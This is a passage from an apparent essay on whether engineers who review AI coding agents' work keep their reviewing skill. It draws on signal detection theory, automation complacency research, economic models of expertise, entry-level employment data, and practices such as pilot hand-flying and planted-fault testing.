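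*The longitudinal validity of performance-based promotion in the NBA* (Schleu, Klasmeier and colleagues, 2024) found a much weaker relationship among all 329 head coaches up to 2020. How well a coach had played accounted for less than 2% of the variation in success over the first three seasons (a standardized coefficient of 0.13). Coaches who had played in the league won an average of 35.4 games a season, compared with 33.3 for those who hadn't. The researchers also tested whether coaches who had been better players became better at putting together an effective group of five on the court, which is a matter of judgment. They found no sign of it, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a sizable effect.

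In both studies, having been good at the work helps a little, though the size of the effect differs. A coach also has to motivate players, who may listen more readily to a former star, whereas an AI agent's effort doesn't depend on what its supervisor used to do. Coaches who never reached the NBA may still have played at a lower level, so the studies mostly compare great players with lesser ones and don't show how someone who had never played would do.

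### Which reviewers find faults in code

Research on code review is closer to the question, but nearly all the reviewers studied also write code, so it can't cleanly separate the effects of writing code from those of reviewing it. *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* analyzed 1.5 million review comments from five Microsoft projects. The share of a reviewer's comments that were useful rose steeply during their first year at the company. New employees presumably already know how to program, so the improvement probably comes from learning how the company's systems work, which they may do by writing code, reviewing it, or both.

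In two large open-source projects, Qt and OpenStack, parts of the software had more faults after release when more of their reviewers lacked expertise in them, which suggests that this expertise matters. But many developers on these projects reviewed code for parts of the system where they had written none, so reviewing without writing isn't new.

Effort seems to matter as well as knowledge. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (2015) examined 11,736 reviews in Qt and found that files that later turned out to be faulty had received less rigorous reviews. Hasty reviews may have missed the faults, or a rushed team may have both written worse code and reviewed it less carefully. Reviewers also mostly raised maintainability issues, such as documentation, and seldom asked whether the code worked correctly. Human reviewers were therefore missing faults well before agents arrived,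 and a reviewer who misses one today hasn't necessarily lost any skill.

### Lost skill or a higher threshold

Reviewers can find fewer faults because they have become worse at telling faulty work from sound work (lower sensitivity) or because they need more suspicion before they object (a higher response threshold).

Signal detection theory separates the two. It assumes that every change arouses some suspicion in the reviewer, and that faulty changes arouse more on average than sound ones, with some overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Researchers can calculate it from the share of faulty changes a reviewer objects to (the hit rate) and the share of sound changes (the false alarm rate):

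d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 changes are faulty. A reviewer who catches 80% of the faulty changes and wrongly objects to 5% of the sound ones finds 16 faults and has a d′ of about 2.5. The table compares this reviewer with three others.

| Reviewer | Faults found (of 20) | Sound changes rejected (of 980) | Share of objections that are right |
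|---|---|---|---|
| In good practice (d′ = 2.5) | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Has lost skill (d′ = 1.5, same false alarm rate) | 9 | 49 | 15% |
| Objects less often (d′ = 2.5, 1% false alarms) | 11 | 10 | 53% |
| In good practice, but approves half the changes unread | 8 | 25 | 25% |

The reviewer who objects less often misses nine faults, more than twice as many as the reviewer in good practice. A manager could easily mistake this reviewer for the best of the four, because they delay only ten sound changes and most of their objections are right.

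The manager could solve this by asking for more objections. Going back to the old threshold would catch about five more faults and hold up about 39 more sound changes, which is worthwhile if a missed fault does more than about eight times as much harm as a false alarm. The same request would help little with the reviewer who has lost skill. That reviewer would have to reject about 250 sound changes to find 16 faults again, and would need to relearn the work to do any better.

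Inattention can look like lost skill, as it does with the reviewer who approves half the changes unread. Their overall hit rate is 40% and their false alarm rate is 2.5%, which gives a d′ of about 1.7, even though their ability hasn't changed. A company could check whether the problem is attention or skill by giving them a batch of changes to review in a quiet room with plenty of time. If they catch 80% of the faults there, they need fewer changes to review or more time rather than a programming course.

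Mitchell and colleagues list lost skill, reduced vigilance and overreliance as effects of prolonged AI use. All three make oversight worse, so if reviewers find fewer faults, we can't tell from that alone which one is the cause.

### How attention lapses

In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. He had people stare for two hours at a hand that moved around a blank clock face in small steps and occasionally jumped two steps at once. They missed about one in six of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than one in four after that. The decline was probably in their attention, since half an hour is hardly long enough to lose the skill of seeing a double jump.

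An engineer who watches an agent work or approves its actions one by one is in a similar position. Someone who reviews finished code can take breaks, so they should find it easier to avoid the decline over time.

Reliable automation causes a different problem, which psychologists call complacency. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automatic system monitored the engine. When the system's reliability stayed the same, they noticed about 33% of its failures. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they noticed about 82%. People whose only task was to watch the engine noticed nearly all the failures.

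In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice didn't remove it. So a programmer who keeps up their coding skill still may not look closely at an agent's output, especially while supervising four others. Pilots' minds also wandered more when a computer did the navigating.

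Rare faults are also easy to miss. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, 2005) asked people to look for a tool in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Two years later, further experiments by Wolfe and colleagues found that rarity hardly affected people's ability to tell whether a target was present. Instead, people needed more evidence before reporting one, so they said "nothing there" more readily and raised fewer false alarms.

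Trained professionals at work also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added mammograms to the ordinary workload of a breast screening practice, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers among them. When radiologists read the same mammograms in a batch where half showed cancer, they missed 12%.

If code reviewers behave the same way, they will miss a larger share of faults as agents improve, even if they lose no skill and fewer faults get through in total. Reading code takes more thought than searching a picture, so the exact rates are unlikely to be the same, but the reason for the higher threshold probably still applies. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in 50 changes can reasonably expect to find nothing wrong in the next one.

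Heavy workloads make all of this worse. In the survey by Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 53% of developers said they had less patience and focus for code review than before AI, while 19% disagreed. Mitchell and colleagues write that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual thinking to careful analysis in the middle of a task. An engineer who has been clicking "approve" all morning may approve the double refund too.

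### Does reviewing keep the skill alive?

Reviewing exercises much of the skill it requires. A careful reviewer reads code, works out what it does and traces problems to their causes. The programmers Dissanayake and colleagues tested got quick feedback and improved within one session. Collins remained a good judge of physics for years without doing any, though he learned mostly from conversation.

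Without quick feedback, a reviewer who approves nearly everything could get worse for months without knowing it. Reviewers also see a finished solution before trying to think of one, so they may get little practice at working out what it should contain, a skill they need to spot missing requirements. Shen and Tamkin suspect that programmers learn a good deal from running into their own errors, which people who only review code don't get to do.

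No study appears to have tested whether reviewing alone is enough to stay good at reviewing. A convincing study might take 150 programmers who both write and review code and randomly assign 50 to only review for a year, 50 to only write, and 50 to keep doing both. If the programmers chose their own groups, the results could be misleading, because those who chose to stop coding might have been worse at it, or better at reviewing, from the start.

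Before and after that year, all the programmers would review a set of changes whose faults the researchers already knew. The set should include bugs, but also missing requirements and poor designs, where practice at doing the work probably matters most. The researchers would have to count false alarms as well as faults found, to tell whether the programmers had become worse at spotting faults or more reluctant to report them. The programmers would review half of the changes in a quiet session with plenty of time, and the other half mixed into their normal work.

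If the people who only reviewed got worse in their normal work but not in the quiet session, the problem would be their attention or their threshold. If their sensitivity fell in the quiet session too, but held up among people who both wrote and reviewed code, reviewing alone would not be enough to keep the skill. If the people who only reviewed did well in both settings, companies could worry less about experienced staff who no longer write code. A separate group of beginners who had only ever reviewed would show whether people can acquire the skill that way.

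People willing to keep writing code by hand for a year might be the hardest to recruit, since Shen and Tamkin had trouble finding people who would do it for about an hour.

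## Will demand for expert reviewers produce more of them?

If people need hands-on practice to stay good at reviewing, companies may run short of good reviewers as agents take over the work. Optimists can answer that a shortage raises pay, which draws people into the trade. Catalini and colleagues built a model in which cheap execution makes expertise more valuable but also takes away the practice people need to acquire it.

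### Scarcer expertise, worked through

Catalini and colleagues divide work by whether anyone can measure the result. Making code pass a set of tests is measurable work, while noticing what the tests leave out is not. The two kinds combine into effective labor, L_E, which is how much useful work people and machines do together:

L_E = L_nm^(1−α) × L_m^α

L_m is the capacity for measurable work. It comes from people's own hours of execution and from the machine execution that people can check. L_nm is the capacity for everything else, mainly directing agents and checking what no test covers. α, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each. Because the two are multiplied, no amount of one can make up for having none of the other.

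The capacity for unmeasured work depends on skill as well as time:

L_nm = S_nm × T_nm

T_nm is the time people spend directing and checking, and S_nm is their expertise, so an hour from someone with twice the expertise counts double. Expertise grows with study and practice and fades without them:

yearly change in S_nm = δ × T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ) − d × S_nm

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
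| T_e | Time spent studying |
| T_m | Time spent doing measurable work by hand |
| T_sim | Time spent on simulated practice |
| σ | How realistic the simulation is, from 0 to 1 |
| γ | The weight of study compared with practice, from 0 to 1 |
| δ | How fast people learn |
| d | How fast expertise fades |

If people keep the same habits long enough, their gains and losses in expertise balance, and expertise settles at a level proportional to T_e^γ × (T_m + σ × T_sim)^(1−γ).

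Suppose α and γ are both 0.5, so all the powers are square roots, and every quantity is 1 before agents are introduced. Agents then raise L_m 100-fold. People do only 1% as much work by hand and get no simulated practice, but they study and check for as many hours as before. In the long run, their expertise falls to √0.01, or 0.1, and effective labor rises to √(0.1 × 100), or about 3.2.

| | Before agents | Agents, old expertise kept | Agents, practice at 1% | Agents, practice at 25% |
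|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Effective labor | 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Value of a unit of expert capacity | 1 | 10 | 32 | 14 |
| Value of an hour of a typical expert's time | 1 | 10 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

The last two rows show how much one more unit of capacity, or one more hour, would add to effective labor. With practice at 1%, an extra unit of expert capacity adds about 32 times as much as before, as the optimists predict. But a typical expert's hour contains only a tenth as much capacity, so an extra hour adds only about three times as much. The economy gains only about a quarter of what it would have if people had kept their skill (2.2 instead of 9).

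Restoring practice to a quarter of its old level recovers more than half of what was missing. If people used to spend 20 hours a week on hands-on work and 20 on checking, a quarter is five hours. Even if those hours came out of checking time, effective labor would be about six times its old level, nearly double what it is with almost no practice.

The loss also takes time to appear. If expertise fades by about 10% a year, a typical expert still has about 65% of the old level five years after the practice stops, and effective labor is eight times what it was. After 20 years, expertise is at 22% of its old level, and effective labor is less than five times what it was.

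### Which results come from the assumptions

Catalini and colleagues state that they assume judgment and measurable work are complements, so their model can't be evidence that judgment will become more valuable. Their definitions also favor that conclusion, because they count any kind of checking as measurable work once a machine can do it. What remains for people is then, by definition, the part that machines can't supply.

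They also assume, in a simpler version of the model, that people do less by hand as agents improve. That seems realistic, but a company could choose to keep people doing more of the work by hand.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the form of the equation. In the simpler version, study and practice add up instead of multiplying. If hands-on work were the only source of expertise, cutting it to 1% would cut expertise to 1%. Effective labor would then be √(0.01 × 100) = 1, so agents would bring no gain.

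Perhaps the most important assumption is that checking teaches people nothing. T_nm, the time people spend on checking, doesn't appear in the equation for expertise. Whether reviewing maintains the skill is an open question. Suppose an hour of checking taught a quarter as much as an hour of hands-on work, and people started with 20 hours a week of each. Expertise would then fall by a little over half instead of nine-tenths, and effective labor would rise almost sevenfold.

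The example is too optimistic in holding L_m at 100 while expertise falls. Catalini and colleagues count machine work only if people can afford to check it. In their model, the cost of checking a task falls with expertise and rises with the time its outcome takes to show, because somebody remains responsible until then. If experts lost nine-tenths of their expertise, the longest delay they could vouch for at the same wage and budget would fall from 30 days to three. The double refund, which comes to light weeks after the release, would be beyond that limit. Companies might let AI do that checking instead, but AI checkers tend to miss the same problems the agents miss.

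### Who pays for the training

Someone who kept the old level of expertise while everyone else lost it would be worth ten times as much per hour as a typical colleague. With a reward that large, one would expect people to seek training and companies to offer it. Radiology suggests that people do seek training when pay is high, because applicants filled nearly all the training posts when it was. But limits on public funding held down the number of posts.

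Companies may be reluctant to train expert reviewers because rivals can hire them away. In Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem*, the economist Luis Garicano recalls Gary Becker's point that firms underinvest in skills that workers can take elsewhere.

Trainees have usually paid for their training by accepting less than their simple work is worth. Garicano notes that a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. Suppose a software company spends $40,000 a year of its senior engineers' time on teaching a junior, whose simple coding is worth $100,000. The company can pay the junior $60,000 without losing money, even if the junior leaves as soon as the training ends. If agents reduce the value of the junior's work to $70,000, the company can pay only $30,000. If they reduce it to $30,000, the junior would have to pay the company $10,000 a year.

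Few juniors could do that. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, points out that they also can't easily borrow the money, because a bank can't repossess what someone has learned. Their labor is all they have to offer, and automation lowers its value while raising the value of the expertise they want.

However, some of what a reviewer learns, such as how the company's own systems work, is no use to a rival, so the company has good reason to pay for that training. The underinvestment should be worst in general skills, such as recognizing a design that will fail in a year.

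### When apprenticeship survives

AI may also make trainees more valuable by helping them do advanced work sooner and giving them more to learn. *Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, compares these two effects using the ratio of a fully trained person's output to that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The paper's main result is that if this ratio is above e, about 2.72, training is guaranteed to stay at least as profitable as before AI.

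In a simplified version of the argument, e comes from continuous discounting. A trainee works for nothing, can leave at any time, and stays only because the firm still has more to teach, so the firm teaches slowly. Suppose both discount the future at a continuous rate of 25% a year, so that a benefit four years away is worth 1/e, or about 37%, of the same benefit now. A trainee who already produces 37% of an expert's output then does as well by leaving now as by working four more years for nothing and then earning an expert's full income.

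The firm can make the training longer only by teaching less at the start, which makes the trainee less productive. With these numbers, the most profitable length is four years, and the trainee starts at 37%, or 1/e, of an expert's output. AI that produces less than this doesn't reduce the firm's profit, because the firm would have taught the trainee that much at the start anyway. With better AI, the firm has to start the trainee at a higher level, which leaves less to teach and shortens the period of free work.

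| AI's output alone | Trained expert's output | Ratio | Length of training | Firm's profit from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before AI) | 100 | – | 4 years | 100 |
| 20 | 100 | 5 | 4 years | 100 |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | 2.8 years | 94 |
| 80 | 100 | 1.25 | 11 months | 49 |
| 80 | 250 | 3.1 | 4 years | 250 |

In the fourth row, the firm may stop taking trainees if it also has to pay for desks and supervision. In the last row, AI is just as good but has made experts two and a half times as productive, so training is more attractive than ever. The incentive to train therefore depends on whether AI raises what experts can do as fast as it raises what it can do alone. A company would have to track both to find out, according to Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026).

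Where the bargain fails, training has to be funded another way. Rayo suggests that trainees could commit to lower pay after their training, governments could offer grants or loans, or universities could bring students to a higher level before they start work. Garicano cites a scheme in Singapore that refunds firms up to 90% of wage costs when they provide certified training.

Even someone who can afford the training may hesitate, since it pays off only if the skill stays scarce long enough. Catalini and colleagues describe a "codifier's curse", in which experts' corrections become training data for the next generation of agents. An expert who refuses to supply this data mostly just gives up the income, because another expert will supply it. If a course costs $100,000 and adds $30,000 a year to a graduate's salary, it takes more than three years to pay for itself. A student who expects agents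 to master the skill within two years would be sensible not to take it.

In Ide's model, expertise could also suffer without any fall in the number of junior jobs. Suppose an outstanding engineer used to train four juniors but now needs only two, and the other two find work under a mediocre engineer. All four still have jobs, but two learn less and will later have less to teach. The opposite could happen if AI saved the outstanding engineer enough supervision time to run more projects and take on six juniors.

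### What has happened to entry-level jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month through June 2026. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 25 had fallen about 11% since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while in less exposed occupations it had risen about 10%. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%.

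The gap for young workers arose mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more as an aid, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This fits the idea that AI replaces simple execution and complements judgment. But base pay has adjusted much less than employment, so there is little sign yet of the high salaries that are supposed to attract new experts. The data exclude bonuses and shares, so total pay could have changed more than base pay.

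Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they control for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. It has also kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But it shrinks when they control for how much education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before generative AI. Education could be a rival cause, or AI could act through it, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach from books.

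The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the three economists add that estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how they do the analysis. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

Hosseini and Lichtinger compared firms and found that those that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. They describe generative AI as "seniority-biased technological change", which Ide takes to mean a technology that replaces entry-level execution and complements expert judgment. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may have been planning to hire fewer juniors anyway.

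A November 2026 report by two American research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, covers the whole white-collar job market. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while the share across the economy barely changed.

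The 1.5 million figure depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. Their baseline period for job postings includes that boom, so part of the decline may be a return to normal.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by five percentage points among graduates in the majors most exposed to AI, and that their earnings fell by 13%. Part of the earnings drop came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. This is the kind of shift Ide worries about, although lower-paying employers don't necessarily train people less well. In *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, Phil Hill (2026) considers the new research on majors stronger evidence that AI plays a role, but thinks the correction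 in technology hiring is still part of the explanation.

By contrast, Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no unusual rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The result held when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. This is compatible with the other findings, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop isn't unemployed. The study also covers all recent graduates, so losses in a few occupations may hardly affect the total.

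These studies make it likely that young people have fewer ways into the occupations most exposed to AI, but how much of this is due to AI remains uncertain. The studies also provide little evidence about expertise. If 19% fewer people start in an occupation and the rest learn as much as before, it will eventually have about 19% fewer experts. The loss in the worked example was much larger, at nine-tenths, because people in work got almost no practice. What juniors do on the job may therefore matter more than how many are hired.

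### Thirteen beginners in Brazil

*Verification-Conditioned Use* (Bastos and Ribeiro, 2026) reports on interviews with 13 interns and junior developers at Brazilian companies. Twelve of them used AI at work, and most decided when to use it based on whether they could check the result. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do." Another had let AI write a business rule for a financial project without understanding the rule. The client noticed a mistake, and the team had to undo the affected operations.

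This is more caution than one might expect from beginners, but people would like to believe they are cautious. Nearly all the participants thought that AI makes developers dependent, yet nearly all denied being dependent themselves. One who admitted it felt capable of almost anything with AI, but not without it.

In 12 of the 13 interviews, participants no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something, because AI could tell them. Instead, they asked about design, or whether their solution followed the company's rules. This partly supports the hopeful side of Garicano and Rayo's argument, since the juniors were getting to advanced questions early. But most participants also thought they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and making mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's quiz results suggest they may be right, at least about those who let AI do the work.

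Most participants said it had become harder to get a first job. Several thought employers now valued the ability to judge code more than the ability to write it, and some said companies preferred one senior developer with AI to several juniors. Bastos and Ribeiro call this a "formative paradox", because employers want beginners to have critical judgment, which developers used to build by writing the code that AI now writes. Some tried to avoid this problem by asking AI for explanations, or by refusing to use code they didn't understand.

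Bastos and Ribeiro recruited people largely through personal contacts, and everyone they interviewed already had a job or an internship. The interviews therefore leave out people who couldn't find work. They also can't show how well the participants could judge code. Only some participants blamed AI for the harder job market, and hiring of beginners had already slowed for other reasons.

### Measuring skill and learning separately

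A company can't tell from its juniors' output whether they are becoming experts. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the skill people already have from the formation of new skill. Records of AI use cover millions of conversations, but they mostly show skilled people using what they already know. Experiments measure learning, but mostly among students and with about a thousand participants at most.

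AI help can improve students' work while reducing what they learn. Fan cites a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students, in which an AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered them on a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm on the exam. In another trial, students who had used an AI assistant did better on a later test taken without it.

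Fan proposes linking people's records of AI use, with their consent, to their scores on tests taken without AI. People would take one test before a period of AI use and another some time after it, and both would include unfamiliar problems. Researchers would also randomly vary whether the AI gave answers, hints or feedback, or evaluated the person's own attempt. The difference between the two scores would measure how much each person had learned, regardless of how much they had produced in the meantime.

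Fan has not yet run this study, and its tests would measure unaided performance. To find out whether juniors are becoming good reviewers, a company would also have to test how well they find faults in an agent's work. It should report the results for juniors and veterans separately, so that the veterans' skill doesn't hide a problem among the juniors.

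## How supervisory skill can be maintained

A company that wants its engineers to keep catching agents' mistakes can have them do some of the work by hand or rehearse failures in a simulation, as airlines do with pilots. It can also plant faults for them to find, or change how they use AI day to day. All of this takes working time, and researchers have tested hardly any of it on people who review AI agents' work.

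### Doing some of the work by hand

US federal regulations require airline pilots to keep in practice. Under eCFR's *Pilot qualification*, pilots may not fly for an airline unless they have made three takeoffs and landings within the previous 90 days, either in the same type of aircraft or in an approved simulator.

The American minimum of three landings in 90 days is easy to check but low. The long-haul pilots whom Haslbeck and Hörmann tested had made two to four landings in the previous month. That rate is at least twice the minimum, yet they flew less accurately than short-haul pilots. The rule also doesn't measure how good the landings are, just as the minimum reading rules for radiologists only count scans.

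The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines, warned in 2013 that manual handling errors had increased and that constant use of automation could leave pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. The agency suggested flying by hand when the workload is low, according to AVweb's *FAA Urges Maintenance Of Manual Flight Skills*. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) encouraged airlines to adopt policies that keep pilots proficient at manual flying, both in training and on ordinary flights. But airlines don't have to follow this advice, and some pilots avoid hand flying because it might trigger alerts in their airline's data monitoring.

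Hand flying also leaves out much of what a supervisor needs to practice. Werfelman (2017) reports that the FAA defines manual flight in terms of controlling the aircraft's movements. A pilot can therefore practice it while the computer still works out the route. The pilots in the Boeing 747 simulator had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Casner and colleagues think this skill may depend on how actively pilots follow the automation.

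A programmer who only typed out code from an agent's plan would have the same problem. The engineer at the online shop could practice the thinking as well by spending a day designing, writing, and debugging a small feature. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest rotating people between versions of the same task with and without AI.

One such day a month would take about 5% of an engineer's time. Nobody knows whether that is enough, or whether it would make anyone better at catching an agent's faults. The studies that link recent practice to pilots' skill measured how accurately the pilots flew, which is closer to writing code than to reviewing it.

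### Taking back control for ten minutes

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether a period of manual work helps people notice when automation fails. As in the 1993 experiment on complacency, participants flew a simulated aircraft while an automatic system monitored the engine. Partway through, some of them had to monitor the engine themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. Afterwards, this group noticed more of the automation's failures than participants who had left the engine to the automation throughout.

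*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists this experiment among several in which moving tasks between people and machines improved performance or preserved skills. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats the benefit of occasionally returning control to people as well established.

By contrast, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency. Both findings could be right if more practice at watching a machine helps little, but doing the machine's job for a while reminds people what to watch for.

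Ten minutes of manual work probably restored attention rather than skill, because people don't forget how to read an engine gauge within an hour. Fixing one change by hand might help an engineer who has been approving changes all morning. An engineer who has written no code for a year would probably need much longer, since ten minutes may not be enough even to understand the code.

### Rehearsing failures

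Simulators let people practice handling failures that are rare or dangerous in real work. This is expensive for pilots. According to the FAA, a simpler training device is enough for some manual practice, but pilots need a full flight simulator to practice full stalls or flying without reliable airspeed. Programmers can practice with just a copy of the shop's software and a program that imitates the payment company. In Catalini and colleagues' economic model, the value of such practice depends on how realistic it is.

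Realistic practice includes surprise. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Every pilot responded correctly when emergencies came up the way they do in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came up in unfamiliar ways. Geven concluded that pilots need to practice recognizing an emergency in its many forms, which predictable drills don't teach.

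Another experiment tested this idea on 20 airline pilots. All practiced handling engine and rudder failures in a simulator for about half an hour. Half knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times, while the other half had to work out what was wrong in conditions that kept changing. Then everyone faced a new combination of engine and rudder trouble. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice.

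The two groups showed no clear difference in how quickly they identified the failures in the final test, so the benefit of varied practice seems to have come from understanding how to fly the damaged aircraft rather than from noticing the problem sooner. But that comparison included only the 17 pilots who correctly named the engine failure and the 12 who correctly named the rudder failure, so it could have missed a real difference. The groups also did about equally well when the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a problem neither had practiced. All the tests took place on the same day as the practice, so it is unknown how long the benefit lasts.

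For the shop's engineers, this suggests varying the exercises and not announcing the fault. One month the payment company might answer late, and another month a refund might go out in the wrong currency. Some exercises should contain no fault, because engineers who know there is always one learn only to keep looking until they find it. Even varied exercises may not prepare them for a kind of failure they have never practiced.

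### Planting faults in the work

Airports test luggage screeners with a method called threat image projection. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. It then notifies the screener that the weapon they reported wasn't real, or that they missed one. Screeners therefore see many more weapons than they otherwise would, and the airport learns how many they catch.

A company could do the same with an agent's code. For example, a colleague might take a correct version of the refund code, delete the marker that prevents double refunds, and put the faulty version in the engineer's normal review queue. After the engineer approved or rejected it, the system would reveal the fault and restore the correct version. A separate safeguard would have to keep planted faults out of the released software, because a forgotten one could do as much damage as a real one.

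The planted faults should be ones that the automatic tests miss, since reviewers don't need to catch what the tests already catch. They should also include missing requirements and poor designs, which take more work to plant than a wrong sign. An AI model could produce them with little effort, but its faults might be the kinds that AI checkers already find.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed fault could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. But a single miss is weak evidence of lost skill, and even 40 planted faults give only a rough estimate of one person's detection rate. If a reviewer catches 30 of the 40, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%. Someone who reviews 100 changes a month, four of them with planted faults, would need ten months to review 40 planted faults.

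Comparing two periods takes even more faults. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 75% to 60%, a company would need about 150 planted faults in each period. A team of eight with five planted faults each per month would reach 160 in four months. If the team caught 120, its true rate would probably be between 68% and 81%. Planted faults can therefore reveal a decline much sooner in a team than in one person, as long as the faults stay about equally difficult.

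The company also has to count objections to sound changes, since a reviewer could catch every planted fault by objecting to everything.

Planted faults also make reviewers more alert. If 2% of an agent's changes are faulty and the company plants faults in another 4%, reviewers encounter faults three times as often. The added alertness is good for the company, but it probably makes the measured catch rate higher than it would be without the planted faults.

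People may stay more alert after the planted faults stop. In Wolfe and colleagues' later search experiments, short periods of practice with frequent targets and full feedback helped people stay ready to report targets when targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment also caught more hidden faults after learning how they had done, although they may have just been getting used to the task.

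Mitchell and colleagues warn that keeping such records is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use them to judge performance. That might also make the measurement less accurate, because if reviewers' pay depended on catching planted faults, they would have a reason to warn one another or learn what planted faults look like.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest the easier option of watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same. But reviews may get shorter either because reviewers are paying less attention or because they have learned where to look. Testing reviewers with planted faults could show which it is.

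### Changing how people use AI

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having people record their own view before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other ways of making people think before accepting advice, in an experiment with 199 people. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice with an explanation, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. However, among the radiologists who got altered AI advice, deciding first barely reduced how often they followed it.

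Before seeing the code, an engineer can think about what it should do. The shop's engineer might spend the first five of the twenty minutes listing ways that refunds could go wrong. Someone who has written "the payment company answers late" has a reason to look for the repeated request. Making the list also lets reviewers practice working out what a solution should contain, which they would otherwise rarely do. It reduces the reading time from 0.6 to 0.45 seconds per line, but neither is enough to read the code properly.

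*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) similarly suggests that experts explain their decisions in writing or describe in advance how the work might fail. It warns that people who get too many requests to check something will approve them automatically, and therefore proposes saving these steps for uncertain or important decisions.

People can also ask AI for explanations instead of solutions. The programmers who did this in Shen and Tamkin's experiment learned more, although they may have been more curious to begin with. Some AI products have learning modes that encourage this by asking guiding questions. But *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) points out that withholding answers can discourage weaker learners, and that people may find ways around the restriction. Withholding answers also makes little sense for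 an agent whose job is to do the work.

Maier and colleagues tested whether people would choose to do more themselves if they saw how much they were relying on AI. In August 2026, 704 British adults did ten practice problems in fraction arithmetic, then six more without help. For the practice problems, most had an AI assistant that was supposed to give the full answer only on request.

After each practice problem, some participants got a short message that described how they had used the assistant, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. Others got points, which had no cash value, for working independently. A correct answer earned ten points if they had worked alone or asked only for guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer. A fourth group with the assistant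 got both the messages and the points.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Later problems solved alone |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with reward | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

The feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a later problem alone by about half (odds ratio 1.51). Averaged over the groups, people who got feedback solved about 66% of the later problems, compared with 60% for people who had the assistant without feedback.

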